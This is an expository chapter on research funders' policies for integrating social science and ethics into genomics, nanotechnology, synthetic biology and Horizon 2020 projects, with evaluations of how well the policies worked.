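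A project's subject probably affected how much its scientists cared about the social research. The social research that Ontario Genomics lists from earlier rounds includes studies of how to give genetic results to participants in autism and cystic fibrosis research. The scientists on those projects had to decide what to tell participants anyway. A project on agricultural pests included an analysis of Canadian biotechnology regulation, and its scientists could ignore that analysis until they had a product to sell.

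### What the federal evaluations found

The department's evaluators gave a favourable assessment in 2020, crediting Genome Canada with bringing natural scientists together with social scientists and humanists. In their survey, 81% of researchers said that Genome Canada had significantly helped enable GE3LS research, and 69% gave it some of the credit for improvements in that research. In an analysis of publications from 1997 to 2016, Canada ranked ahead of the United States and the United Kingdom for GE3LS research that was both specialised and influential.

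These results show that Genome Canada built up a field, but they provide little evidence about integration. The survey went to participants in projects Genome Canada had funded, and 31% replied. The two questions concerned the quantity and quality of GE3LS research, so a sociologist who had published ten good papers without affecting any experiment could have answered yes to both. The evaluators made recommendations about technology platforms, reporting requirements and data, but none about GE3LS.

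Industry Canada, as the department was then called, had reported more doubts in 2015, based on an evaluation that the research firm Science-Metrix completed in 2014. Nearly 80% of the GE3LS researchers in the evaluation's survey said Genome Canada had effectively increased the quantity of research in their field, and 60% said it had improved the quality. Many people in Canada and abroad strongly supported putting GE3LS into every large project. But in the interviews and case studies, many researchers called the combination a "forced fit", and they disagreed about how well it had worked. Science-Metrix found too little evidence to link integrated GE3LS with faster or easier use of genomics research.

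The choice of cases may have made the fit look worse than it was. Science-Metrix took its eight case studies from agriculture, fisheries, forestry, energy, mining and the environment. It left out human health, where scientists are most used to dealing with ethics and where Genome Canada spends most of its money. It also interviewed only two or three people for each case.

In the same survey, 22% of the 48 GE3LS researchers reported that their work had led to new or improved public policies or programmes, compared with 10% of the 53 project leaders. Only 5% of the GE3LS researchers reported direct transfer of technology into products or services, compared with 27% of the project leaders. The samples are small, but the results suggest that GE3LS researchers, like their American counterparts, influenced government more often than they influenced the technology.

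Some foreign experts Science-Metrix interviewed warned that a universal rule would waste money on projects with no GE3LS issues to study. Genome Canada had already made one exception. In 2013 it launched the Genomic Applications Partnership Program, in which companies and public bodies help pay to turn research into products. It did not require a GE3LS component there because it thought integration might not suit small, targeted projects or those close to application. The exemption is reasonable on grounds of cost, but by Collingridge's reasoning it removes social researchers just when a technology's effects become easier to foresee.

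Science-Metrix recommended that Genome Canada find out how effective integrated GE3LS was, and then write criteria and guidelines for using it. It did not advise abandoning the rule.

### The expert review

Genome Canada later appointed an expert panel, chaired by the bioethicist Eric Meslin, to review integrated GE3LS. In Genome Canada's interview *GE3LS Talk with Dr. Eric Meslin*, he presented the review as the kind of self-examination that leading organisations carry out. However, the panel's question was whether integrated GE3LS effectively helped translate genomics research into use, which is almost identical to the question Science-Metrix had told Genome Canada to answer.

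Meslin strongly supports the approach, but he said that "simply putting a GE3LS researcher into the lab is not especially impactful". He presented this as something people had known for some time and gave no measurements, so it is an experienced insider's judgement rather than a result of the review.

The panel concluded that the GE3LS model still had many strengths but needed improvement. In Meslin's summary, Genome Canada had to make it easier for GE3LS researchers and genomic scientists to work together. It also needed to build more GE3LS capacity, especially with the regional centres, and to show the value of the research by taking a stronger national lead on it. He thought Canada already had plenty of unused expertise.

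A stricter rule would not have solved these problems, and might have made the shortage of capacity worse. In the 2018 agriculture and fisheries competition, Genome Canada received 73 pre-applications for a pool of about $90 million, including co-funding, which was enough for at most 18 projects at $5 million to $10 million each. So more than 50 teams were planning GE3LS research that the competition could not fund, and competing for the limited number of people who could do it.

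Genome Canada knew it needed more social science and humanities scholars. Its *Corporate Plan 2019 2020* (2019) describes a $2 million scheme with the Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council, the national funder for those fields. The scheme had approved ten projects. One of its purposes was to reach scholars who might not know about Genome Canada, in the hope that they would later join applied genomics teams. The voluntary scheme was thus helping to supply the researchers that the compulsory rule required.

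### Teams led by a social question

In response to the review, Genome Canada committed to fund more GE3LS research outside the large genomics projects. Ontario Genomics' *Genomics in Society Interdisciplinary Research Teams (GiSIRT)* describes the programme that followed. The programme had a precedent in a three-year, $2 million network that Genome Canada began funding in March 2016 for the GE3LS researchers in the 17 health projects. These researchers had been working separately on questions common to many of the projects, such as how to judge whether a new genetic test is worth its cost.

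*Request for Applications Genomics in Society Interdisciplinary Research Teams*, Genome Canada's call for the 2019 competition, gives the reason for the new teams. GE3LS research inside large projects mainly examined the issues those projects raised, but some obstacles to using genomics affected a whole sector. For example, a lawyer attached to one cattle-breeding study can work out how regulators will treat that study's product, but is poorly placed to find out what Canadians think of gene-edited food.

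Genome Canada offered each team between $500,000 and $1 million, and required it to raise at least as much again elsewhere. The main conditions on membership were:

- **Disciplines.** At least three researchers from different disciplines had to be leaders or co-investigators.
- **Genomic scientists.** The team had to show that it had engaged and integrated appropriate genomic scientists. Reviewers also judged how well the plan combined their expertise with that of the other members.
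- **Users.** People who could act on the findings, such as companies, producers or regulators, had to be part of the team and help to develop the research plan.

The grant could not pay for laboratory work such as DNA sequencing. This protected the money for social research but gave genomic scientists less financial reason to take part. Those who joined were probably interested in the question, whereas a geneticist who needs a GE3LS component to qualify for $5 million may not be.

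On 2 March 2020 Genome Canada announced $5.8 million for three research teams, including $2.6 million of its own money. One team is studying why farmers, food companies and consumers accept or reject gene-edited beef and dairy products, focusing on edits that might improve animal welfare. Another is developing tools to help Arctic wildlife managers use genomic data, much of which now goes unused in environmental decisions, and is also covering the legal and ethical issues, including Indigenous rights. The third is examining how health systems can collect and share the data needed to judge whether cancer treatments matched to a tumour's mutations work and are affordable.

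These questions are too broad for a component of a single laboratory project, and the answers could influence which technologies scientists develop. If the cattle team found that shoppers would accept an edit that spares calves a painful procedure but not one that speeds up growth, breeders would have a reason to work on the edit that spares pain. If they did so, the social research would have changed a technical decision earlier than most embedded researchers could. Ontario Genomics describes the teams' plans but does not say whether any laboratory has acted on their results.

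Social research in the programme was still tied to the funder's interest in getting genomics into use. Genome Canada's call opens by discussing the uptake of innovations, and the co-funding rule favours topics that a company, charity or provincial government wants to pay for. A team that doubted whether anyone should edit cattle at all might have struggled to raise half a million dollars. The programme was also small. The 2018 agriculture and fisheries competition alone was worth more than 15 times as much as the programme's three teams combined.

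Genome Canada still required its large projects to include a GE3LS component, and it made collaboration with genomic scientists a condition of the new grants. Its experience suggests that a mandate can reliably put a social researcher on a project, but that the funder must do more to make the placement worthwhile, such as train enough researchers and fund work on questions that no single project would cover.

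### Current policy

Genome Canada still requires a GE3LS component in all its "challenge-driven initiatives", its term for programmes built around a practical problem. By 2023 these initiatives also had to include a wider strategy on genomics in society and spend money on public engagement and on getting research into use. Genome Canada's president, Rob Annan, told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Science and Research in May 2022 that all of the organisation's projects had interdisciplinary teams that included social scientists.

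The policy also limits what those social scientists can ask. Genome Canada's *Genomics in society* requires integrated GE3LS research to address factors affecting the progress and application of the project's genomics, with questions "aligned with, and complementary to, the overall project goals". A GE3LS researcher can therefore help a team to build a better trout chip, or explain why fishery managers might not use it. A researcher who wants to ask whether the province should spend the money on restoring rivers instead would do better to apply for a stand-alone grant.

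## Social researchers inside American nanotechnology and synthetic biology laboratories

In December 2003 the United States made it a legal goal to integrate social and technical research throughout nanotechnology, the field that works with matter at a scale of about 1 to 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre). Congress let the funding agencies decide what integration meant in practice, and social researchers entered laboratories on very different terms. Some visited for a few weeks with a set of questions, while others joined the staff for years.

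### The 2003 nanotechnology law

In the *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003), the US Congress told federal agencies to consider ethical, legal and environmental concerns while researchers were still developing nanotechnology. These included its possible use to build artificial intelligence "which exceeds human capacity". The agencies had to set up a research programme on these subjects and hold public discussions, such as citizens' panels. They also had to integrate societal research with technical research "insofar as possible", and require new interdisciplinary nanotechnology centres to include "activities" on societal concerns.

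These duties were weak. A centre could meet its obligation with a public lecture, and an agency could decide that very little integration was possible. Congress authorised about $3.7 billion for five agencies over four years but reserved none of it for social research. The law did, however, require the agencies to report each year what they spent on societal concerns. It also required the National Research Council, part of the National Academy of Sciences, to judge every three years whether the programme had considered those concerns adequately.

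Congress also wanted the agencies to speed up commercial use and keep the United States ahead of other countries. Fisher and Mahajan, in *Integrating societal concerns into nanotechnology R&D*, describe the two sets of aims as "dueling technology policies" within one law. A laboratory subject to both had good reason to meet the societal requirement with as little effort as possible.

The officials who planned the federal programme had mixed motives for inviting social scientists. *Caring for nanotechnology?* (Viseu, 2015) quotes two of them, Mihail Roco and William Bainbridge, who hoped in 2001 that social scientists would increase the benefits of nanotechnology and reduce the risk of "debilitating public controversies". Congress returned to the idea in a 2022 law, which, as Karabin and colleagues note, requires a new directorate of the National Science Foundation (NSF), a major federal funder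 of basic research, to include ethical and social considerations in funding proposals.

### Where the money went

NSF put much of its effort into separate institutions. In 2005 it set up two Centers for Nanotechnology in Society, one at Arizona State University, to study the field's social effects. The federal programme also paid for outreach and education at technical centres, and for a few social scientists to work in technical facilities.

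Viseu reports that the programme claimed to have spent $182.2 million on "education and social dimensions" from 2006 to 2010, or 2.3% of its budget. She cites David Guston's estimate that most of this paid for education, and that societal research received between 0.5% and 1% of the budget. That would be roughly $40 million to $80 million over five years. The US genome programme set aside a much larger share of its budget for ethics.

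Social scientists published 308 articles on nanotechnology between 1998 and 2007, but an engineer may never see such articles or may find nothing in them to act on. In *Specificity and Engagement*, Shumpert, Wolfe and colleagues (2014) argue that ethics scholars can communicate widely with scientists only if they link each social issue to characteristics of the technology that matter in the laboratory. For example, a chemist can act on a finding that one coating makes a particle persist in river mud, but not on a general warning that nanotechnology may threaten the environment.

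Viseu and a colleague interviewed nanotechnology practitioners about how they dealt with social and ethical issues. They concluded that federal policy had made it normal to include such issues in some form. But the practitioners met the obligation mostly through outreach and education, or treated it as a personal choice about what to study. On this evidence, ethics and technical research usually had some contact at most, without being integrated.

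### How a STIR study works

The best-documented attempt to go further came from Arizona State University. Erik Fisher had spent 33 months in an engineering laboratory developing what became socio-technical integration research (STIR), which embeds a researcher in a laboratory for 12 weeks. NSF then funded him to test whether a stay shorter than his own would work in many kinds of laboratory.

Fisher and Guston (2012), in *STIR*, describe the original plan, in which ten doctoral students from nine universities in six countries would each work in two laboratories that did similar research, usually in different countries. A student first needed a laboratory's agreement, then spent time watching the work and learning enough science to follow it. One took a graduate physics course taught by the director of the laboratory she was visiting. Another became good enough at copying DNA to help her hosts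 with experiments.

During the visit, the student met individual scientists regularly to go through the four questions of the STIR protocol. Suppose a chemist has half a litre of liquid containing silver nanoparticles left over from an experiment. The conversation might go through these steps:

1. **Opportunity.** The chemist has to get rid of the liquid today, which is a decision even if she has always poured it down the sink.
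2. **Considerations.** She mentions time, cost and the laboratory's rules. The visitor asks whether anything else matters, and she wonders what silver does to the bacteria in a sewage works.
3. **Alternatives.** She could pour the liquid away, pay for hazardous-waste collection or make less of it next time.
4. **Outcomes.** They discuss what each choice would mean for her, the laboratory and people outside it.

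The visitor does not recommend an answer, and the chemist can still choose the sink. Later the visitor tells the whole group what he has observed, and he keeps recording decisions to see whether they change.

Hosts often said at first that they had nothing to discuss. The director of one genetics laboratory told Shannon Conley, a visiting political scientist, "We don't really make decisions around here." After one of the exercises, a member of the laboratory exclaimed, "I guess this really is a decision!"

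### What changed in the laboratories

Fisher and Guston report that a researcher in an environmental engineering laboratory told Bastien Miorin, a visiting student, that discussing how the group disposed of nanomaterials was "a waste of time". He also dismissed the idea that the public might be concerned. Soon afterwards, the researcher stopped putting nanomaterials in the municipal waste and called a meeting to decide whether the group should treat them as hazardous. The group couldn't settle the question, but he and Miorin concluded that such conversations could at least reveal gaps in policy.

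In another laboratory, the visitor Daan Schuurbiers asked critical questions about ethics and safety in a presentation. This started a vigorous argument, and several people began wearing their lab coats again. One said he had been meaning to do so but had expected it to raise eyebrows.

A third change was to an experiment in Britain, where Paul Ellwood visited a researcher studying whether nanoparticles in dishwasher detergent stick to plates. Tests of the wet part of the cycle had found none. After the idea came up in a session with Ellwood, the researcher switched to testing the dry part, which was much more revealing. Ellwood concluded that the protocol had helped the researcher consider more issues than his innovation partners were raising.

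These are changed technical decisions, the fourth degree of integration, but they are small. People resumed wearing lab coats, which they already knew they should do. The dishwasher tests matter to anyone who eats from the plates, but a colleague with no interest in ethics could have suggested the same switch. In his project report to NSF, Fisher also counts a treatment process that one laboratory shortened by nearly 15 hours. He takes such gains as evidence that scientific creativity and attention to society reinforce each other. Another explanation is that scientists benefit when an outsider asks them to explain what they are doing.

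### How far to trust the results

The project eventually covered 30 studies in 13 countries, in nanotechnology, synthetic biology, neuroscience and other fields. In 93% of the studies, laboratory researchers came to see their work differently, and in about two-thirds they adjusted their procedures or the direction of their research. Fisher also compared the studies by how often the visitor used the protocol to structure the collaboration. The counts below are inferred from his percentages.

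| Use of the protocol | Studies | Studies that recorded a change in research practice |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 11 | 11 |
| Infrequent | 11 | 9 |
| None | 8 | 0 |

The pattern is striking, but the visitors chose whether to use the protocol. Those who got on well with the laboratory would have found it easier to arrange repeated sessions, and might have prompted changes by any method. Visitors who disliked the protocol may also have been less interested in changing how scientists worked, and so less likely to look for changes. The protocol also gives visitors a detailed account of each decision, which makes later changes easier to notice.

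Both laboratories in each pair had a visitor, so the design can show how two settings differ but not what would have happened without a visit. Laboratories revise their procedures all the time, so some changes might have happened anyway. Fisher says that the collaborations made the science more responsive to social concerns and the research more efficient and creative, but his percentages show only that changes "correlated" with the conversations.

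The hosts were also willing, and a director who regarded ethics as a nuisance could have refused, so the results are weak evidence about laboratories in general. The visitors recorded the changes, and Fisher, who had devised the protocol, compiled the results. Some hosts, presumably among the most satisfied, supported his account. Three laboratory directors joined him in a letter to *Nature*, and nine people from the host laboratories agreed to present alongside their visitors at a workshop in Washington.

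Fisher and Guston give one report on whether the changes lasted. A year and a half after hosting Schuurbiers, a director said that some changes had "stuck" and others had not. He thought changes lasted only if they related to the graduate student's own research motivations. If he was right, a change that mainly benefits the public may not last after the visitor leaves, unless somebody makes it a laboratory rule.

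Despite these weaknesses, the disposal case is hard to dismiss, because the researcher changed his practice soon after rejecting the conversation that seems to have prompted the change. No funder had told his laboratory to accept a visitor. NSF paid for the project separately, and the hosts contributed mainly their time. STIR is therefore an example of separately funded social and technical research integrating voluntarily, although the social researchers made nearly all the effort.

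### The in-house social scientist at Cornell

Ana Viseu spent much longer in her laboratory than the STIR visitors did in theirs, but found it harder to influence. In 2003 NSF invited universities to bid to run a national network of facilities where researchers could use nanotechnology equipment. It asked applicants to list social and ethical issues and to explain how engineers would cooperate with social scientists and ethicists. A group of 12 sites led by Cornell University won after promising to embed social scientists in the network. Viseu worked at the Cornell facility from 2004 to 2007.

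The facility had about 30 full-time staff and equipment worth more than $100 million. Its director told Viseu that ethics was a small part of the effort, adding, "That's why there's only one of you and not 5 of you." Colleagues introduced her as the "ethics coordinator", although she was not an ethicist and wanted to study how the facility worked. She spent three nights learning to make tiny structures in the cleanroom, which won her some respect from the technical staff. The director was also pleased and planned to list her visit as outreach in the annual review.

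Their expectations clashed again when Viseu and her supervisor sent undergraduates two readings on the social side of laboratory work. The director disliked the readings and compared them to teaching the language of mathematics instead of "2 plus 2 equals 4". Viseu acknowledges that he may simply have preferred practical examples to theory. But he also wanted a list of social and ethical issues for scientists to work through, whereas she thought researchers had to discover the issues by studying the work.

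Her most practical proposal was about safety. The staff were planning training videos for the cleanroom equipment, and she suggested asking users which machines they found difficult. After an awkward silence, the manager said that perhaps the staff could talk to users who were "accommodating", which, as Viseu points out, would probably leave out the people having trouble. Her suggestion was no more radical than the changes STIR recorded, but she made it alone, in front of a group who had already agreed that these users were a problem.

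The facility most wanted Viseu to produce a website with a large database of publications on the ethics of nanotechnology. She objected that other groups were already compiling such databases and would do it better. The facility insisted, and featured the website prominently in its annual reports to NSF. The funding condition produced a post and a website, but very little joint work. The managers seem to have been satisfied, since they asked her to stay another six months when she found a permanent job elsewhere.

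This is Viseu's side of the story, and she says she waited years until she felt it was safe to publish. She also says that many other embedded researchers, mainly women, have told her of similar experiences, and that researchers usually discuss failures at conferences rather than in print. Published case studies therefore probably make embedding look more successful than it is. STIR's overall figures are less open to this criticism because they include the ten studies that recorded no practical change.

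Viseu's experience of enforced integration led her to favour a return to largely separate funding. Ideally, she would like more stand-alone funding for social science. Failing that, she would build on the organisation of the genome project's ethics programme, which she credits with funding important critical scholarship, but give the new bodies more independence. She also recommends embedding teams instead of individuals, letting them decide what to study, giving the host no control over their funding, and having other social scientists evaluate their work.

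### SynBERC and "human practices"

Synthetic biologists redesign living things to do new jobs, such as making fuel or destroying tumours. The Synthetic Biology Engineering Research Center, or SynBERC, began work in 2006, aiming to turn biology into an engineering discipline. The University of California, Berkeley led it, with other laboratories at institutions including Stanford, Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The bioengineer Jay Keasling directed it.

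The National Science Foundation (NSF) agreed to fund the Synthetic Biology Engineering Research Center (SynBERC) on a condition. Paul Rabinow and Gaymon Bennett, the anthropologists who took charge of the centre's social research, recall that NSF refused to confirm the award until the centre added an "ethics" component. Jay Keasling, the centre's director, and his colleagues were willing to add one. Rabinow and Bennett renamed it "human practices", and it became the fourth of the centre's main research strands.

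Rabinow and Bennett wanted to do more than study the consequences of other people's inventions. Their paper *From Bio-Ethics to Human Practice* argues that ethicists, anthropologists and biologists share the same problems, so collaboration must go further than observation, advice or oversight. *Synthetic Collaborations and Experimental Human Science* (Sharp, 2012), a sympathetic summary of their later book, reports that they thought the genome project's ethics research had been too detached from the laboratory and from funding decisions. They also thought that a list of known dangers would not prepare anyone for the unfamiliar risks of a new field.

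This gave the strand an enormous subject. OpenWetWare's *SynBERC:Human Practice*, the centre's page on a wiki for biologists, says that the strand examined intellectual property, how economic, political and cultural forces might shape synthetic biology, and how synthetic biology might in turn affect security, health and welfare. In his slides *Human Practices*, Rabinow gave the strand's "metric" as "Flourishing". A biologist could not easily work out from that word what to change in an experiment, and NSF would have struggled to tell whether the strand was succeeding.

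### Two accounts of the breakdown

Jennifer Gollan reported on the dispute in the *New York Times* in October 2011, and GMWatch reprinted her article as *Lab fight raises U.S. security issues* (2011). GMWatch campaigns against genetic modification, but the article gives both sides. In March 2010 NSF criticised parts of SynBERC's work on security and risk as "primarily observational in nature rather than proactive and developmental", and said that progress would require new leadership. Six months later Drew Endy, a Stanford bioengineer and SynBERC's strategic director, replaced Rabinow as head of the strand. Rabinow stayed as a researcher until he resigned in July 2011, and three of his doctoral students also left their posts.

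Rabinow said he had proposed practical ways to improve security in memoranda, papers and conversations with Keasling, and that the centre had largely ignored them. He feared that someone could order harmless-looking DNA sequences and assemble a dangerous virus. He had begun to worry about "how profoundly irresponsible these guys are". Sharp reports that in their book, Rabinow and Bennett say they met dismissal, lack of interest and sometimes open hostility.

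Keasling replied that Rabinow had neither explained what he wanted to do nor done it. SynBERC's administrative director, Kevin Costa, said that Rabinow had never produced a practical handbook that scientists or companies could understand. Companies had also asked for advice on communicating with the public after an accident but never received it. Rabinow answered that his work was not hard to understand and that a communication plan was not his responsibility.

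The two sides agreed that the centre had not put Rabinow's ideas on security into practice, but disagreed about whether he had given it anything usable. NSF's criticism supports Keasling on that point. It also makes Rabinow's replacement less "mysterious" than Sharp suggests, although NSF declined to tell Gollan why it wanted a new leader. But Keasling also thought it "kind of far-fetched" that a terrorist would obtain and customise sequences through a company, and SynBERC said that its DNA and proteins were the same as those biologists had used since the 1970s and posed no new threat. Leaders who held these views might not have used even an excellent handbook.

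Costa thought the biologists were looking to Rabinow to lead, while "he was waiting for the bioscientists to show more enthusiasm". NSF had made the strand a condition of the award, but that did not oblige anyone on the technical side to act on its findings. It might have helped to require a security plan that Keasling and Rabinow both had to sign by a deadline in the first year. They could have argued over its wording then, rather than accusing each other in a newspaper four years later.

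NSF had the power to enforce its condition, and it recommended changing the leader of the social research. Rabinow and Bennett were in a weak position to resist. Viseu, drawing on their book, reports that they were the only participants who depended entirely on SynBERC for money.

The strand continued under Endy with a narrower purpose and a shorter name. Palmer and Endy (2013), in *Synthetic Biology Practices at SynBERC*, say that the "Practices Thrust" was meant to help evaluate and guide best practices and policies. Both were in Stanford's bioengineering department, so they could advise laboratory researchers as colleagues, which probably made their advice easier to use. But it also meant that the strand was run by people professionally committed to the field.

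### Roles that social researchers end up playing

British social scientists faced similar problems in their own synthetic biology projects. They describe their approach as "post-ELSI", meaning they want to collaborate with scientists on the research itself instead of studying its implications from outside. Post-ELSI writers call for experiments in working together, open discussion of goals the two sides do not share, and a willingness to take risks.

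*Taking roles in interdisciplinary collaborations* (Balmer, Calvert, Marris and seven colleagues, 2015) distinguishes roles that social scientists choose, roles that others assume they have, and roles "foisted upon" them. The distinction helps to explain what went wrong in the American cases. Viseu chose to be an ethnographer, her colleagues assumed that she was an ethicist, and the facility made her the keeper of a database. Rabinow saw himself as an equal partner in the research, while the centre's managers expected a security adviser who would write a manual.

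Both roles at SynBERC were reasonable, since an engineering centre that handles DNA needs practical safety advice and an anthropologist is entitled to study how the centre makes decisions. But one person could not easily do both, and the two sides evidently did not settle early which job NSF was funding. NSF contributed to the confusion by asking for an "ethics" component, because the biologists and the anthropologists understood "ethics" differently.

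STIR avoided some of this trouble by giving its visitors a limited role from the start. They asked questions about current work, did not claim superior moral knowledge and left after about three months. Even so, one scientist told Anthony Stavrianakis, a visiting anthropologist, that she had been wary at first because she expected talk of "ethics" to threaten her research. She later said she could imagine ethics and science working well together.

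Stavrianakis links the two projects because he was also one of the doctoral students who left SynBERC with Rabinow. *From Anthropologist to Actant (and back to Anthropology)* (Stavrianakis, 2015) draws on his time in STIR to examine what positions an anthropologist can take in such collaborations. Its subtitle includes the word "impasse", which suggests that the short format did not remove every difficulty.

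### Short conversations and standing strands

The STIR visitors had more visible effects than Rabinow, although neither they nor he could order a scientist to do anything. The visitors usually talked to a person who could make the change under discussion. A researcher can put on a lab coat or stop throwing nanomaterials in the bin without asking anyone. Rabinow's security proposals needed the support of the centre's directors and the cooperation of laboratories at several universities, so he depended much more on formal backing, which he did not have.

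The visitors also talked with the scientists about the experiment in progress, so even a scientist who cared nothing for social theory could get something useful from the conversation. Their visits were short and their funding came from elsewhere, which made it easier for them to ask awkward questions and for their hosts to tolerate them. Viseu had to raise similar questions with colleagues she would see every day for three years, at a facility that paid her salary.

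STIR's advantages also limited what it could do. A visitor who asks about decisions already under way in a laboratory will rarely reach the question of whether a field needs rules on who can buy synthetic DNA. Miorin's conversations revealed a gap in the rules on nanomaterial waste, but neither he nor his host could fill it. SynBERC's human practices strand was meant to deal with problems of that size, which remain important even though the strand failed.

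The comparison is also uneven because SynBERC was one centre with a bitter personal dispute, while STIR's figures combine 30 studies in laboratories that had agreed to take part. Someone more diplomatic than Rabinow might have achieved more, and some STIR visitors achieved nothing. Still, the cases give a funder good reason to match the arrangement to the decision it hopes to influence. A funder that wants to improve everyday laboratory practice can pay for independent visitors and ask laboratories to volunteer. If it wants a centre to adopt security rules, it should require the director to respond to the social researchers' proposals and should not let the centre control those researchers' salaries.

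## The European Union's responsible-research requirement

Horizon 2020, the European Union's research funding programme for 2014 to 2020, had almost €80 billion for subjects from quantum computing to farming. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, wanted all this research to take account of society, so it made "responsible research and innovation" (RRI) a theme of the whole programme, created a separate budget for work on science and society, and marked hundreds of funding topics as needing the social sciences and humanities. These measures covered far more research than Genome Canada's rule that every large project include social research, but individual teams found them much easier to ignore.

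### What Horizon 2020 asked for

The Commission divided RRI, its version of the "responsible innovation" policy, into six "keys": public engagement, gender equality, science education, open access to publications and data, ethics, and governance. A physics group could make progress on the first four without meeting a social scientist or changing an experiment. It could hold an open day, hire more women, visit schools and publish its papers free online.

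As Meier and Byland explain in *A new Horizon for Society?* (2020), Horizon 2020 was the first EU research programme with responsible research and innovation (RRI) in its founding law. Article 14 made RRI a "cross-cutting issue", so even a project that only developed technology was supposed to consider it. But RRI was one of many such issues. The European Commission's *Ex-post evaluation of Horizon 2020* (2024) lists 15, including climate change, small businesses and cooperation with countries outside the EU. The evaluators found that promoting these issues without dedicated budgets or instruments had caused difficulties, and that some had no clear owner or no indicator of progress.

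RRI did at least have money. Meier and Byland report that the Commission earmarked €0.5 billion for it in the parts of the programme covering industrial technology and "societal challenges" such as health and energy. Another €462.2 million, about 0.6% of the whole budget, went to a programme called Science with and for Society, which paid for research on RRI and for efforts to change how universities and funders work. Kania and Bucksch (2020), in *Integration of Social Sciences and Humanities in Horizon 2020*, describe one of that programme's projects, InSPIRES, which tested new kinds of "science shop" to give community groups a say in research. According to the European Research Executive Agency's *Horizon 2020 funds 35 new projects to bring science and society closer* (2020), the programme's last call attracted 262 proposals for 35 grants. However, a team developing batteries under another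 part of Horizon 2020 had no obligation to work with any of these researchers.

The third measure concerned "topics", the descriptions of research that the Commission invites teams to propose. Officials flagged a topic if they thought the social sciences and humanities, or SSH, would clearly add value. In 2018 they flagged 22 of the 34 topics in food and farming, but only 14 of the 65 in health.

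### What reached the grant agreement

Applicants under topics that mentioned RRI had to explain how they would address it. Under some topics, they also had to include partners from outside science or explain why they had not. These promises could become contractual, because a successful team's description of its work became part of its grant agreement. Teams had little reason to make such promises if their topic did not mention RRI.

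The requirement was weakest at the scoring stage. Novitzky, Bernstein and colleagues (2020) found in *Improve Alignment Of Research Policy And Societal Values* that the six keys were missing from the evaluation criteria in most parts of the programme. Applicants write for their evaluators, so an engineer with a week left before the deadline will probably spend it on the sections that earn points.

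The programme also had no standard document that technical and social researchers had to produce together. Kania and Bucksch, who worked on social sciences and humanities policy at the Commission, wanted to introduce one in the next programme. Their "societal development plan" would set out how a project meant to reach its social goals and use its social researchers. It could become a key deliverable, so that a team's funding might depend on it.

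The contract did cover ethics in the narrower sense of compliance. Proposals involving human participants, animals or personal data had to pass an ethics review before the Commission signed the grant, and the reviewers could add conditions. The review could change how a team recruited patients or stored their records. But a team could satisfy the reviewers with consent forms and approvals from its own university, without collaborating with an ethicist.

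### How much RRI researchers found in practice

Novitzky and colleagues worked on NewHoRRIzon, a research project that Horizon 2020 itself funded. They divided the programme into 19 areas and looked for the six keys in three kinds of evidence:

- **Documents.** They read the Commission's material for each area, from general policy down to calls, proposal templates and evaluation criteria.
- **Interviews.** They spoke to 257 people from seven groups with an interest in the programme.
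- **Projects.** They used software to search the stated objectives of all 13,644 projects then in the EU's public database, with 10 to 12 keywords for each key.

The researchers found RRI less often as they moved from policy towards practice. It was present in general statements of strategy, less common in funding calls and largely absent from the criteria for judging proposals. When people referred to it, they mostly either didn't understand it properly or used it as an "empty signifier", a phrase with no definite meaning. An earlier NewHoRRIzon policy brief, *Lacking integration of societal needs and ethical concerns* (2019), was milder, describing the integration of social needs and values as modest.

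The researchers also cite a survey of more than 3,100 Horizon 2020 grant holders, most of whom did not know the concept of RRI. They point out that these grant holders may still have acted responsibly. A chemist who has never heard of RRI may, for example, publish openly and consult the people who live near a test site.

The keyword search has a similar limitation. A project's stated objectives only summarise what the team hopes to achieve, so a team might consult patients every month without mentioning it there. The search could also count a project that used the word "ethics" once and did nothing about it. It is better evidence of what teams thought worth telling the Commission than of what they did. The finding about evaluation criteria is stronger because it comes from the rules.

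Novitzky and colleagues blame the way the Commission implemented the policy. They want it to write RRI consistently into calls and selection criteria, and to support officials who will promote it across departments. They acknowledge that the concept was unclear and that it competed with goals such as scientific excellence and economic value. Stricter scoring would have given applicants a reason to take RRI seriously, but its six keys differ so much that many applicants would probably have chosen the easiest. The experts Meier and Byland interviewed disagreed about whether to put RRI into evaluation criteria, and some preferred to leave it to universities and other institutions.

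### Counting social scientists

The Commission monitored its third measure, the flagged topics, more closely. Kania and Bucksch give these figures for the parts of Horizon 2020 devoted to societal challenges and industrial technology:

| Year | Flagged topics | Projects with an SSH partner | SSH share of partners | SSH share of budget | Projects with "good" integration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
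| 2014 | 98 | 71% | 26% | 21% | 40% |
| 2015 | 83 | 84% | 27% | 22% | 57% |
| 2016 | 84 | 71% | 27% | 20% | 49% |
| 2017 | 113 | 86% | 28% | 22% | 55% |
| 2018 | 130 | 86% | 26% | 22% | 65% |

These percentages cover only projects under flagged topics. Across all 2018 calls in these parts of the programme, SSH partners received about 8% of the money.

The Research Council of Finland's *Social sciences and humanities played an important role in the Horizon 2020* describes flagged projects as required to include the social sciences and humanities (SSH). Yet 14% of those funded in 2018 had no SSH partner. Kania and Bucksch suggest that some topic descriptions did not make the social side clear and that evaluators lacked guidance. The European Alliance for Social Sciences and Humanities (EASSH), which represents universities and scholarly associations, adds that too few evaluators had expertise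 in these fields. Evaluators without that expertise may overlook or accept a lack of social research in a proposal.

The Commission used four tests to assess the quality of integration. It checked whether SSH partners made up more than 10% of a project's partners, received more than 10% of its budget and supplied more than 10% of its working time, and whether the SSH contributions came from at least two disciplines. It rated integration "good" in projects that passed all four tests, "fair" in those that passed two or three, and "weak" in those that passed one.

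Suppose ten organisations share €4 million to develop a heart monitor. Two of them, a law faculty and an economics consultancy, receive €600,000 and do 15% of the work. The project passes every test and counts as good, even if the lawyers and economists write their reports without speaking to the engineers. If the Commission raises the thresholds to 20%, the same project passes only the test on disciplines and counts as weak. Kania and Bucksch call the thresholds "in a sense arbitrary" and show that the share of good projects in 2018 falls from 65% to 49% under the stricter ones.

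The scores also leave out some real collaboration. An organisation counted as an SSH partner only if at least 66% of its experts on the project had a background in these fields. A cardiology department that hired an ethicist to work alongside five engineers would not count, although this arrangement is the most likely to affect a design. Kania and Bucksch recognise that such experts may still play an important role.

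A project could also score well without any technical researchers, because none of the four tests required them. In the part of the programme about European societies, 84% of partners were SSH partners, and 95% of projects had good integration. The health section of the monitoring report cites SoNAR-Global as an example of best practice. Social scientists led this consortium, which built an international network of social scientists to prepare for epidemics. Its work was useful and included a study of vulnerable people in Kampala just before the Covid-19 pandemic, but it is an odd example of integration with medical research.

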